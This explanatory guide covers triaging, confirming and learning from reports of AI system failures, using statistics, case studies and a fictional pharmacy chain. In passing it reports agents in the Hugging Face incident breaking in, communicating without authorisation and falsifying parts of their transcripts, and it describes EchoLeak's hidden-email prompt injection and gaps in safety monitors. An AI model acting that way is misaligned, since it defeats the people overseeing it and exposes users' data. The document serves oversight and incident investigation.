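An alarm on the total number of complaints doesn't show where the problem is, so engineers also divide them into slices, such as one app version on one kind of phone. If they watch 50 slices, any of the 50 can set off an alarm by chance each week. The table assumes that the slices don't overlap and that their counts vary independently.

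| What staff watch | Complaints that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm each week |
|---|---|---|
| One total that averages 50 | 75 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 50 slices that average 50 each | 65 in any slice | 7 in 10 |
| 50 slices that average 50 each | 75 in any slice | 1 in 35 |
| 50 slices that average 50 each | 83 in any slice | 1 in 1,600 |
| 50 slices that average 1 each | 5 in any slice | 1 in 6 |
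| 50 slices that average 1 each | 7 in any slice | 1 in 240 |

A large company with 50 complaints in every slice can bring false alarms back down by raising the threshold from 75 to 83. The pharmacy chain has only 50 complaints altogether, an average of one per slice, but its slices are still worth watching. If six extra complaints all concern one version on one kind of phone, the total rises from 50 to 56, which is within the normal weekly range, but that slice rises from 1 to 7. A fault like Claude's routing error in 2025 may show up this way.

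Because of social media, complaints are not independent. Suppose each person who complains unprompted leads three others to complain, so complaints arrive in groups of four. The average is still 50 a week, but the variance is four times as large and the standard deviation is about 14. A week with 75 complaints is only 1.8 standard deviations above average, and a week about that bad would occur by chance two or three times a year. The chain should therefore estimate the normal spread from its own past counts instead of assuming a Poisson distribution.

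It can also plot complaints by the date of the conversation rather than the date they arrived. A popular post may prompt complaints about conversations from the past several months, while a new fault produces a cluster that begins on a particular day. Complaints prompted by a post can still be true, since some customers may not have known until then that they could report a failure.

### The proportional reporting ratio

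The number of complaints can stay level while their content changes. Drug-safety analysts look for such changes with the proportional reporting ratio. They take the share of reports on one drug that mention a particular side effect and divide it by the share for other drugs. An AI company can calculate the same ratio using versions in place of drugs and failures in place of side effects.

Suppose a company that makes a coding assistant receives 1,200 reports in a month. Deleted files are mentioned in 30 of the 200 reports about its newest version, compared with 20 of the 1,000 about older versions.

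ratio = (30 / 200) / (20 / 1,000) = 15% / 2% = 7.5

The 95% interval is about 4.3 to 12.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculation doesn't require usage figures, so it is useful for an outside database that has many reports but no count of how many people use each version.

However, the ratio can be 7.5 even if the new version deletes files no more often than the older versions. Suppose people gave the new version 3 million tasks that month and gave the older versions 2 million. Both would then have produced 10 reports of deleted files per million tasks. The ratio is high because the new version drew far fewer complaints about everything else, 57 per million tasks compared with 490. A company can therefore raise the ratio for deleted files just by fixing its assistant's other faults.

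The ratio can also hide a real problem. If the new version were slow and drew another 1,300 complaints about its speed, deleted files would account for 30 of 1,500 reports, or 2%, and the ratio would fall to 1.

Programmers are more likely to notice and report vanished files than subtle errors in their code, so even the number of reports per million tasks does not measure the rate of harm. News coverage of deleted files could also increase reports about the version in the news. Because the ratio is high, the company should check the logs for those 30 reports to see whether the assistant ran a delete command.

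### How many people triage needs

The work depends on how many reports arrive, what share of them are valid, and how long each kind takes:

hours = valid reports × hours per valid report + invalid reports × hours per invalid report

Suppose 15% of the coding company's 1,200 monthly reports are valid and take two hours each, while the rest take ten minutes:

180 × 2 + 1,020 × 1/6 = 530 hours

If each employee has 100 hours a month for triage after meetings, training and holidays, the company needs six people. The 15% is close to the share of curl's first 477 reports that described vulnerabilities. *bug bounties in the mythos era* gives a slightly higher figure of 19% for Sophos' own programme, which has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions. Both figures are for security reports, and the share could be very different for complaints from ordinary users.

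The time staff spend on invalid reports can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Stenberg explains that the worst reports are usually the quickest to dismiss, while a long, well-written report of a problem that doesn't exist can take a long time to disprove. If the coding company's invalid reports each took 45 minutes instead of 10, the total would rise to 1,125 hours, and the company would need 12 people to handle the same number of reports.

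Each report to curl took three or four members of its seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison quotes in *The pressure* (2026). If the earlier times still held, seven reports a week would take 10.5 to 84 hours. Everyone on the team except Stenberg works on curl part-time, and he says they might have only three hours a week each, which is 18 hours in total for the six of them.

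### Reports written by machines

Some of the AI-written reports that bounties attract are entirely made up. One described in Stenberg's slides named a nonexistent function and included a fake debugging session for a crash that never happened. In 2025, the share of curl's reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Stenberg tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but LWN reports that this worked for only three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters did little good because they could open new accounts.

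After curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports, the reports it received improved. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that the project returned to the HackerOne platform in March 2026, still without rewards. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), low-quality AI reports were no longer a problem. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, even though reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025.

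The end of payments may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. More capable models came out in February, so reporters may have had better tools. HackerOne's figures also showed no meaningful rise in reports to Ruby, Node and Rails over the previous year, although those projects paid rewards too.

Other programmes were still struggling. Submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says most were false or low-quality. On October 1, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty programme until at least early 2027. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid," according to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026).

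A project can charge for reports instead of closing its programme. Firedancer, a software project for the Solana cryptocurrency network, requires researchers to destroy one Solana token for each report they want considered for payment. Stenberg decided against a fee for curl, partly because it would keep out some people who had found real problems. A fee would make even less sense for a pharmacy customer reporting a wrong dose.

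Better reports don't necessarily make triage less work, because an AI tool can correctly identify a bug and still be wrong about whether it is a security problem, which a person then has to check. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg assesses 45 findings from an AI scanner built by Anthropic. His team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

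Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues that the bottleneck is now working out which possible flaws are real, rather than finding them. Anthropic has the same difficulty. In October it had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in other people's software but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that of the 7,349 findings on the company's public list, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

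Whoever runs the tool can do this checking before sending any reports. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

Valsorda also argues that outside reports have lost much of their value because maintainers can run the same models themselves. This is reasonable for flaws in public code but applies less well to failures that users experience. The pharmacy chain could not have learned from a model that a customer's parcel never arrived. The chain can also quickly check for invented reports by looking for a matching conversation in its logs. If there is one, it doesn't matter whether the customer used AI to write the complaint.

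### Language models as sorters

Bounty platforms also use AI to sort the reports they receive. HackenProof, which specialises in cryptocurrency, says AI triages 70% of its submissions without human help, and HackerOne uses AI agents to close clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates. These are the companies' own claims, and Ng gives no error rate for either. HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, so its AI would triage about 4,270 a month without human help. A 2% error rate would mean about 85 mishandled reports a month.

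Some parts of triage are safer to automate than others. If a model suggests the wrong duplicate or misreads a version number, the analyst who opens the case can correct the mistake, but if the model rejects a valid report, probably nobody will look at that report again.

Jailbreak reports are especially hard for a model to sort because they contain text written to make a model misbehave. The model sorting them might follow the instructions in that text, or it might refuse to process the report, as commercial models did during Hugging Face's investigation.

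A sorter can also miss the same errors as the monitor. Suppose the pharmacy chain uses the same language model for its assistant, its medical-error monitor and its sorter, and the model wrongly treats daily methotrexate as normal. The assistant gives the wrong dose and the monitor passes it. When the customer complains, the sorter also treats the daily dose as normal and rejects her report as a misunderstanding. The monitor and sorter add no protection against this error because both share it with the assistant. A model from another company might help, although it could have learned the same error from similar training data.

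The chain can look for this by having specialists read a random sample of the rejected reports. Suppose it receives 650 reports in three months. The sorter passes 250, of which analysts confirm 204, and rejects 400. A pharmacist and an engineer read 100 of the rejected reports and find 9 valid ones, which suggests about 36 among the 400. The sorter's recall, here the share of valid reports it passes on, is then 204 out of 240, or 85%. The sample is small, so the number of valid reports the sorter rejected could easily be 20 or 60.

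Eight of the nine reports in the sample concern wrong doses, so staff read all 60 rejected reports that mention a dose and find that 33 are valid. The sorter had passed only 12 valid reports of wrong doses, so its recall for them is 12 out of 45, or 27%, compared with the earlier 85%.

The chain could fix this by having a pharmacist read every report that mentions a dose, so that the sorter could no longer reject them. If the sorter also passed 20 such reports, the chain receives about 80 in three months, or six a week. At ten minutes each, they would take the pharmacist about an hour a week.

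## Confirming that a reported failure is real

Triage determines who looks at a report and how soon. The analyst who receives it must then answer four questions, each with its own evidence. The table applies them to the case in which the pharmacy chain's agent cancelled a customer's repeat order.

| Question | Where the analyst looks | The cancelled order |
|---|---|---|
| Did the output or action occur? | Logs, and the records of any system the agent used | The order system shows a cancellation from the agent's account |
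| Was it a failure by a stated standard? | A company rule, a law, a reference work | The chain's rules let the agent end an order only if the customer asks |
| Did the AI system contribute to the harm? | The order of events, and other possible causes | No parcel came because no order existed; a pharmacist prevented any harm |
| Can it happen again? | Repeated runs, and similar cases in the logs | Not yet known |

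A reported output may have occurred without being a failure. For example, a customer may quote the assistant correctly but be mistaken about the right dose. An analyst can confirm a failure without reproducing it, because a reliable log is enough to show that it happened once.

Agents can tamper with their own logs. According to Greenblatt, agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the outside investigators examined. The analyst should therefore check an agent's log against a record that the agent can't edit, such as the order system's audit trail.

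Suppose a patient took methotrexate every day and fell ill. The analyst checks whether she read the assistant's answer before she took the first extra tablet, and whether she got the same instruction elsewhere, such as from a misprinted label. If the label was wrong too, the assistant may have been only one of the causes. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the OECD's reporting framework covers this case by distinguishing direct causes from contributing factors. For a near miss, the analyst asks what harm would have followed and what prevented it.

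### How many runs a test needs

One failure in a test proves that the failure can happen again, but one correct answer proves very little. The formula for audits that find no failures also applies to repeated runs. If a failure occurs with probability p on each run, the analyst needs at least this many runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, the formula gives 298.1, so the analyst needs 299.

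| Failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

After 20 clean runs, an analyst can rule out, at the 95% level, only failure rates above about 14%. An assistant that gave 1 patient in 10 the wrong dose would still pass a 20-run test 12% of the time. The rate also remains uncertain when the analyst sees failures. The 3 wrong answers in 60 that the chain's engineer found are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%.

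Running a question 299 times takes little effort, but a pharmacist would need about ten hours to read the answers at two minutes each. For a question about methotrexate dosing, a simple program could pick out the answers that don't say "once a week", and the pharmacist would read only those.

This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and that the conditions match those of the original failure. The analyst needs to match:

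- **The version** of the model and of the software around it. A model's public name may now point to a newer release.
- **The system prompt**, which is the developer's or deployer's standing instructions, including any wording that an experiment gave to some users.
- **The history**, meaning the whole conversation, anything the system remembered from earlier ones, and any long pauses.
- **The tools**, with the same permissions and the same data in them.
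- **The hardware route**, because 299 runs on a healthy server reveal nothing about a faulty one.
- **The settings** that control randomness, such as the temperature and the random seed.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety and security, recommends publishing a similar bundle, including tool versions, configurations and seeds, with every evaluation result. A company that receives reports needs the same bundle for its live system. It should also keep old versions working for as long as it accepts reports about them.

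### Recording a report that nobody could reproduce

"Could not reproduce" is a poor reason to close a case, since it may mean 3 runs or 3,000. It also treats a customer with a log to support her the same as one whose screenshot contradicts the log. Four statuses would separate these cases:

| Status | What the analyst has |
|---|---|
| Reproduced | The failure recurred in a test |
| Confirmed from records | A reliable log shows the failure, but it did not recur |
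| Credible, unconfirmed | A detailed and consistent account, with no log to check it against |
| Contradicted | A reliable log shows a different output |

For the two middle statuses, the analyst also records the number of clean runs and any conditions she couldn't match. An entry might read, "0 failures in 60 runs on version 4.3. Version 4.2 no longer available. Rates above 5% unlikely on 4.3." Whoever receives a similar report later can then see what remains to be tried. A credible report of a possible death may justify a precaution without confirmation, just as Anthropic reversed a change on Claude Sonnet 4 without reproducing the bug there.

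Each entry in the record should also show how certain its information is. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown, and that initial, follow-up and final reports share one identifier. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to 487 public events involving AI agents. Its labels for cause and outcome allow for missing information, so missing evidence isn't mistaken for a finding that nothing happened.

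### Finding the cause of an agent's failure

An agent's failure can be hard to explain because any of the agent's several steps may have gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation investigators use to trace accidents through a chain of causes. It divides the causes of agent failures into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

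| Type of cause | What it covers | Evidence that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | System documentation, change logs, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, tools that fail or allow too much, missing or malicious information | The user's request, outside material the agent read, tool versions, documentation and errors |
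| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for observable errors, without assuming that agents think as people do. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. The reasoning can suggest an explanation, but the analyst still has to test it.

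Ezell and colleagues' main case study shows how little an outsider can establish without internal records. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories don't show whether the model failed to distinguish those instructions from a user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, and these two failures may need different fixes. The case study used only public information, so it is a good argument for keeping logs but a weak test of how well the framework works when an investigator has them.

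The pharmacy chain does have logs for its cancelled order. The analyst first replays the customer's request 20 times on a test order, and the agent handles it correctly every time. She then searches the logs for other customers who asked for a new address and lost an order, and finds nine. Researchers have no standard procedure for searches like this, so *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) offers a general one, with code.

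In all ten cases, the order lookup had returned "status 7". According to the tool's documentation, this means the warehouse has begun packing the order and locked the address. The test order was not locked, so the 20 clean runs had tested the wrong conditions.

The remaining evidence reveals a chain of causes:

- **System factors.** The system prompt tells the agent to cancel a locked order and place a new one. On September 10, engineers limited the agent to two tool calls per request to shorten waiting times. The scaffolding log shows that the agent looked up the order, cancelled it and tried to place a new one, but the limit blocked the third call.
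- **Contextual factor.** The warehouse had locked the address.
- **Cognitive error.** The agent told the customer that it had updated her delivery without checking that the new order existed.

The form's list of tools had shown only the two calls that went through. Without the scaffolding log, the analyst might have concluded that the agent had simply misunderstood the request. She now changes one condition at a time:

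| Conditions, all with a locked order | Orders lost in 60 runs |
|---|---|
| Limit of two tool calls | 41 |
| No limit | 2 |
| No limit, and no instruction to cancel locked orders | 0 |

The limit explains most of the failures. In the two failures that remained after she removed it, the agent cancelled the order and never tried to place a new one. Removing the instruction as well may have fixed this, but the drop from two failures to none could easily be chance. Another 29 clean runs would bring the total to 89, enough to rule out a failure rate as high as 1 in 30.

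### When the analyst needs an expert

An engineer can confirm the lost order without help, but many other failures need someone with particular knowledge:

- A **clinician** judges whether a dose, a diagnosis or a missing warning could harm this patient. A dose that is right for an adult may be dangerous for a child.
- A **lawyer** judges whether an answer misstated the law, or whether a decision was discriminatory or a disclosure of personal data unlawful.
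- A **security analyst** judges whether an attacker could use the flaw, and what it would give them access to.
- A **native speaker** judges whether a phrase is an insult, a threat or a harmless idiom, which a translation may hide.

Experts also disagree, often because the standard they are applying is vague. To measure how often they disagree, the chain can have two pharmacists judge the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose they judge 100 reported answers. They agree that 80 are unsafe and 5 are safe. Only the first pharmacist calls another 10 unsafe, and only the second calls the remaining 5 unsafe. Their agreement rate is 85%.

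That sounds good, but they would often agree by chance because both call most answers unsafe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The first pharmacist calls 90% unsafe and the second 85%, so the agreement expected by chance is:

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

kappa = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model's ratings of mental-health conversations matched human annotators' ratings in 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

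Kappa can also make reviewers' agreement look worse than it is when nearly all the items belong in one category. If each pharmacist had called half of the answers unsafe, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) checked for this effect using Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided categories. Two clinicians independently judged 50 items, with a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.50. Because the two values were so close, most of the disagreement was probably real.

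Reviewers can agree much more closely when asked a narrower question. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians judged whether models had given in to simulated emergency patients in 95 conversations, and their kappa was 0.94. Severity seems harder to agree on. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) compared two AI judges, whose kappa was 0.86 for whether an answer was accurate but 0.37 for how severe the harm was. Human reviewers might agree more than these models did, but the result supports asking experts about accuracy and severity separately.

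The chain should review the answers its pharmacists disagree on. Suppose 12 of the 15 disputed answers gave the right dose but left out the signs of an overdose. One pharmacist counts that omission as unsafe and the other doesn't, and the chain's standard requires only that answers be "safe". Such disputes are probably common, since omissions were the most frequent type of harm in the ophthalmology study. The chain should decide which warnings an answer must include, rewrite the standard, and have both pharmacists judge a new set of answers.

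### Settling disagreements

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people judged disputed cases without seeing each other's decisions, then discussed them together, and colleagues reviewed the results. However, both judges could see two language models' verdicts and reasons before deciding, which may have influenced them. The pharmacy chain should show its experts any AI verdict only after they have written down their own.

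Adding a third reviewer and taking a majority vote can mislead. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the third rater was the author, who agreed with one of the clinicians on 47 of the 50 items. The majority verdict therefore largely followed the author's view, so the paper treats it as secondary. In *SycoEval-EM*, one of three AI judges labelled 7.4% of conversations "avoidance", a category the physicians also sometimes used. The other two judges never used it, so they outvoted the first judge every time.

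A better tiebreaker is an expert who did not write the standard and who gives reasons. The record should include the original verdicts, because a dissent may look more convincing after the next report. If either expert thinks a failure could kill someone, the case stays open until they settle the question.

A language model could serve as an extra reviewer, but evidence on how strict it would be is mixed. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the AI jury tended to be harsher than clinicians when the two disagreed.

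Average agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that GPT-4o, now an old model, agreed with clinicians almost as well as they agreed with each other. But in 61 of 1,350 comparisons (4.5%), the clinician saw a high potential for harm and the model gave a milder rating. The model gave a high-harm rating about 22% of the time. If clinicians did so equally often, the model missed about one in five of their high-harm ratings.

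### How long the evidence lasts

Companies delete conversations to protect users' privacy, and this may also remove the evidence of a failure. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

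Keeping conversations longer only when a monitor flags them doesn't help with missed failures, because the company deletes unflagged conversations on the normal schedule. The customer with the cancelled order complained after 11 days, so a 30-day rule would leave 19 days to check the log. Someone who orders three months' supply at a time might not notice the problem until two months after the log was deleted.

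The chain can prevent some of these losses by automatically preserving the relevant log when a report arrives, before triage. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. The chain could keep conversations for six months if they mention a dose or change an order, and delete the rest after 30 days.

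Records of the system itself are easier to keep because they contain little personal information. Sidhu and colleagues include design changes, documented safeguards and approvals among the records investigators need. The change log that revealed the two-call limit contains no customer information, so the chain could keep it for years.

The customer's consent doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because she can't consent for her sister, whose details are in the same conversation. If the customer refuses, the order system's audit trail would still show that the agent cancelled the order, but not what she had asked for. Restrictions on reading users' conversations slowed Anthropic's investigation of Claude in 2025.

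Redaction makes a log safer to share but can remove the cause of the failure. If the agent fails only on addresses with a flat number, replacing the address with "[address]" hides the problem. The analyst can check for this by running both the original request and the redacted one. If only the original fails, she should replace the real details with invented ones in the same format instead of a placeholder. Even after careful redaction, attackers can sometimes identify people from data without names. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend putting a redacted log in the report and keeping the full one for investigators who need it.

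### Who should judge a developer's failure

The company that holds the logs and old versions often has the most to lose if an analyst confirms the failure. It could choose a lenient standard, stop testing after 20 clean runs, or blame the user for an unclear request. None of this requires dishonesty, since an engineer who expects to find nothing may stop looking early.

According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, AI companies largely investigate and report their own breaches, which critics see as a conflict of interest. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, calls for mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that the EU's reporting rules don't require such investigations. It also recommends that regulators specify which data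 developers must preserve.

How much an outside investigator can find out depends on access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had less access than this. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, and they could publish no more than 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

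Voluntary access can also affect what investigators write. Greenblatt acknowledges that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies and that the team worried about discouraging these companies from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although the investigators stand by their conclusions. An investigator who doesn't need the company's permission would face less of this pressure.

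Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Logs contain users' private conversations and sometimes attacks that work, and details of a model's design may be trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues also cite uncertainty about liability and the risk that regulators lack the expertise to investigate an incident.

These reasons justify limits on publication more than limits on what a trusted investigator can see. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report, for example, it had access to evidence that Anthropic left out of the public version, and it stated publicly that the redactions were justified on balance. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

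Some people in the United States want a public investigator with legal powers. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they would also protect some confidential information by law and limit each inquiry to the incident that prompted it. A bill from Senator Edward Markey would create a five-member board that could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (November 2026) reports on a proposal with support from both parties.

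A federal board would take only major cases, so companies would still judge most reports themselves. The pharmacy chain can reduce the conflict of interest this creates at little cost. The engineers who introduced the two-call limit should explain it to the analyst but have no say in whether she confirms the report. She should write down the standard for confirming the report and the number of runs before testing. For a death or serious injury, the chain should bring in a pharmacist from outside the company, give them the full log, and agree in advance to let them publish their conclusion.

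## Using confirmed reports to repair the monitors

Once an analyst has confirmed a failure, engineers can find out why no monitor stopped it and change the monitor so that it catches the next one. The work has seven steps:

1. Find the event in the logs and save the whole conversation.
2. Establish what each monitor received and what it did. The record should show the text, the monitor's version, the score, the alert threshold that day and, if there was an alert, who closed it and why.
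3. Name the reason for the miss.
4. Search past traffic for similar events.
5. Change the monitor, or whatever else the reason points to.
6. Test the change on cases that played no part in its design.
7. Keep the case as a regression test, which engineers rerun after every later change to check that an old fault hasn't come back.

The second step needs records that a company may not keep. If the pharmacy chain stores only its alerts, it can't later tell an answer that scored just under the threshold from one that no monitor read. Running the conversation through the monitor now shows only how the current version scores it.

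Engineers also have to check that the monitor was working. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes a personal-assistant system in which 67 checks had been executing empty strings for months. Wu later switched a new monitor in that system from trial to active use. According to the daily reports, its verdicts now affected the quality score, but they had no effect because the steps were in the wrong order.

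Many reports require the same repair, so engineers should group them before changing anything. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats two incidents as the same kind if one concrete mechanism would detect or prevent both. Wrong doses of methotrexate and of insulin are the same kind if a table of permitted doses would catch both. If the monitor reads only text, the same wrong dose may need one repair for typed answers and another for spoken ones.

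The search through past traffic should use a different method from the monitor, because the monitor would overlook the same answers again. Engineers could check the past 30 days of methotrexate answers with the simple "once a week" check that the analyst used on repeated runs. This finds other patients who need a warning and can show when a problem began. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched its earlier training records and found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

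### Why 200 failures got through

Suppose the chain's analysts confirm 200 reports over three months, each about a different failure that nobody at the company stopped. The medical-error monitor gives every answer it reads a score from 0 to 1 and alerts a reviewer at 0.80 or above. It logs answers but doesn't block them, so customers still receive the ones it flags.

| What happened | Reports | Would a lower threshold help? | Main repair |
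|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor scored it | 110 | No | Wider coverage |
| It scored below the threshold | 60 | Yes, in some cases | A lower threshold or a better monitor |
| The monitor flagged it and a reviewer wrongly closed the alert | 30 | No | Better review |

A lower threshold can recover at most 60 of the 200, or 30%. It could also make the last group larger, because reviewers with more alerts to read have less time for each.

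The largest group is the 110 failures that no monitor scored. Of these, 70 came from the website's chat window, which the chain launched without connecting it to the monitor. Another 25 were in languages that the monitor skips. The remaining 15 were actions by the ordering agent, such as cancelled orders, which went unscored because the monitor reads only answers.

Bajaj would call all of these gaps incidental, because the company's existing signals could reveal the failure but nobody has deployed a monitor that uses them. A gap is structural if no available signal could distinguish the failure from normal operation. For example, if a customer takes a second drug and never mentions it, an answer that is dangerous for her looks the same in the log as a safe one. The chain would need new information, such as her prescription record, to catch that failure. Without it, the chain has to keep relying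 on reports.

OpenAI's monitoring had an incidental gap in July 2026. The company was already monitoring its models' written reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but it says those monitors did not run on the evaluations from which agents broke into Hugging Face. Closing a gap like this can take a lot of computing power. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company said its wider monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

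A monitor connected to more traffic may still miss the failures there, so the chain's engineers ran the 95 unscored answers through it. Of these, 44 scored at least 0.80, 22 scored between 0.60 and 0.80, and 29 scored below 0.60. The 15 agent actions need a separate check that compares what the customer asked for with what the agent did.

Engineers read the closing notes for the 30 alerts that reviewers wrongly closed. In 18 cases, the reviewer had seen the answer, which gave a correct adult dose, but not the question, which was about a child. The chain can fix that by showing reviewers the whole conversation. It can also occasionally add answers it knows are wrong to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

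### What a lower threshold costs

The monitor scores 25,000 answers a day, nearly all of them good. At the current threshold, it wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. Engineers can estimate the share at any other threshold from a random sample of ordinary traffic:

extra false alarms = good answers scored × (share flagged at new threshold − share flagged at old threshold)

At a threshold of 0.60, the monitor would flag 0.5% of good answers:

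25,000 × (0.5% − 0.1%) = 100 extra false alarms a day

The table assumes that a reviewer takes two minutes over each alert.

| Threshold | Recovered from the 60 low-scoring reports | Good answers flagged | Extra false alarms a day | Extra review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (current) | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 24 | 0.5% | 100 | 3.3 hours |
| 0.40 | 39 | 3% | 725 | 24 hours |
| 0.05 | 60 | 40% | 9,975 | 333 hours |

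The reports understate the benefit, because most failures go unreported. If customers report one failure in 15, as in the earlier example, the 24 recovered reports represent about 360 failures in three months, or four a day. Each extra failure found would then require reading 25 extra false alarms, which takes 50 minutes. Lowering the threshold further, from 0.60 to 0.40, finds another 2.5 failures a day but adds 625 false alarms, which is 250 false alarms, or more than eight hours of reading, for each failure.

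Eight hours might be worth spending on a fatal dosing error but not on a wrong opening time. The chain can therefore set the monitor's threshold at 0.40 for answers about a short list of dangerous drugs and at 0.60 for all other answers. If 500 answers a day mention one of the listed drugs, and the monitor flags as many as 10% of the correct ones at 0.40, reviewers will get about 50 alerts a day about these drugs.

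Wider coverage also brings more false alarms. If the website and the other languages add 15,000 answers a day and the monitor behaves the same way on them, a threshold of 0.60 produces another 75 false alarms a day. False alarms do a different kind of harm when a monitor blocks answers, because each one leaves a customer without an answer she needed.

### Why the repair looks better than it is

With a threshold of 0.60 and wider coverage, reviewers would receive alerts for 120 of the 200 reported failures (60%): the 24 that had scored too low, the 66 that no monitor had scored, and the 30 that the monitor had already flagged. The monitor will probably do worse on failures the engineers haven't seen, because they chose the new threshold after looking at these cases.

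Wu's monitor, an extreme example, had five fixed rules, each based on a past incident. The rules flagged all six outputs from known incidents and none of four sound outputs, but they missed all four false outputs in a further test. Wu had picked those four because no rule covered them, so the result isn't an estimate of the monitor's recall in ordinary use. But it does show that a monitor can score perfectly on old cases and still miss every new kind of failure it was tested on.

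The other problem is that the people who report failures aren't a random sample of those who experience them. Suppose easily noticed failures make up 80% of reports but only 20% of all failures, and a repaired monitor catches 90% of them and 20% of the subtle ones. The monitor would catch 76% of reported failures but only 34% of all failures.

recall on reported failures = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

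recall on all failures = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

Collecting more reports wouldn't close this gap, because later reporters notice the same sorts of failures as earlier ones. To estimate the monitor's recall on all failures, the chain also needs to run it on failures found in its random audits.

### Testing on later reports and new variants

Engineers can still use later reports to check whether they have fitted the monitor too closely to the old ones. After finishing the repair, they leave the monitor unchanged and log its verdicts while more reports come in. Suppose it flagged 27 of the next 60 confirmed failures, or 45%, compared with 60% of the original 200. With only 60 failures, the true share could be anywhere from about 33% to 58%.

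Splitting the old reports by date is safer than splitting them at random. One fault can produce many similar reports, and a random split would put near-copies of the same case in both halves.

The new version must only log during this test, because customers can't report answers that it has blocked. If it blocked everything it flagged, it would appear to catch 0% of reported failures, however good it was. When a failure is too dangerous to let continue during a test, the chain can set aside its 60 newest reports before the engineers see them, test the repair on those, and switch it on at once.

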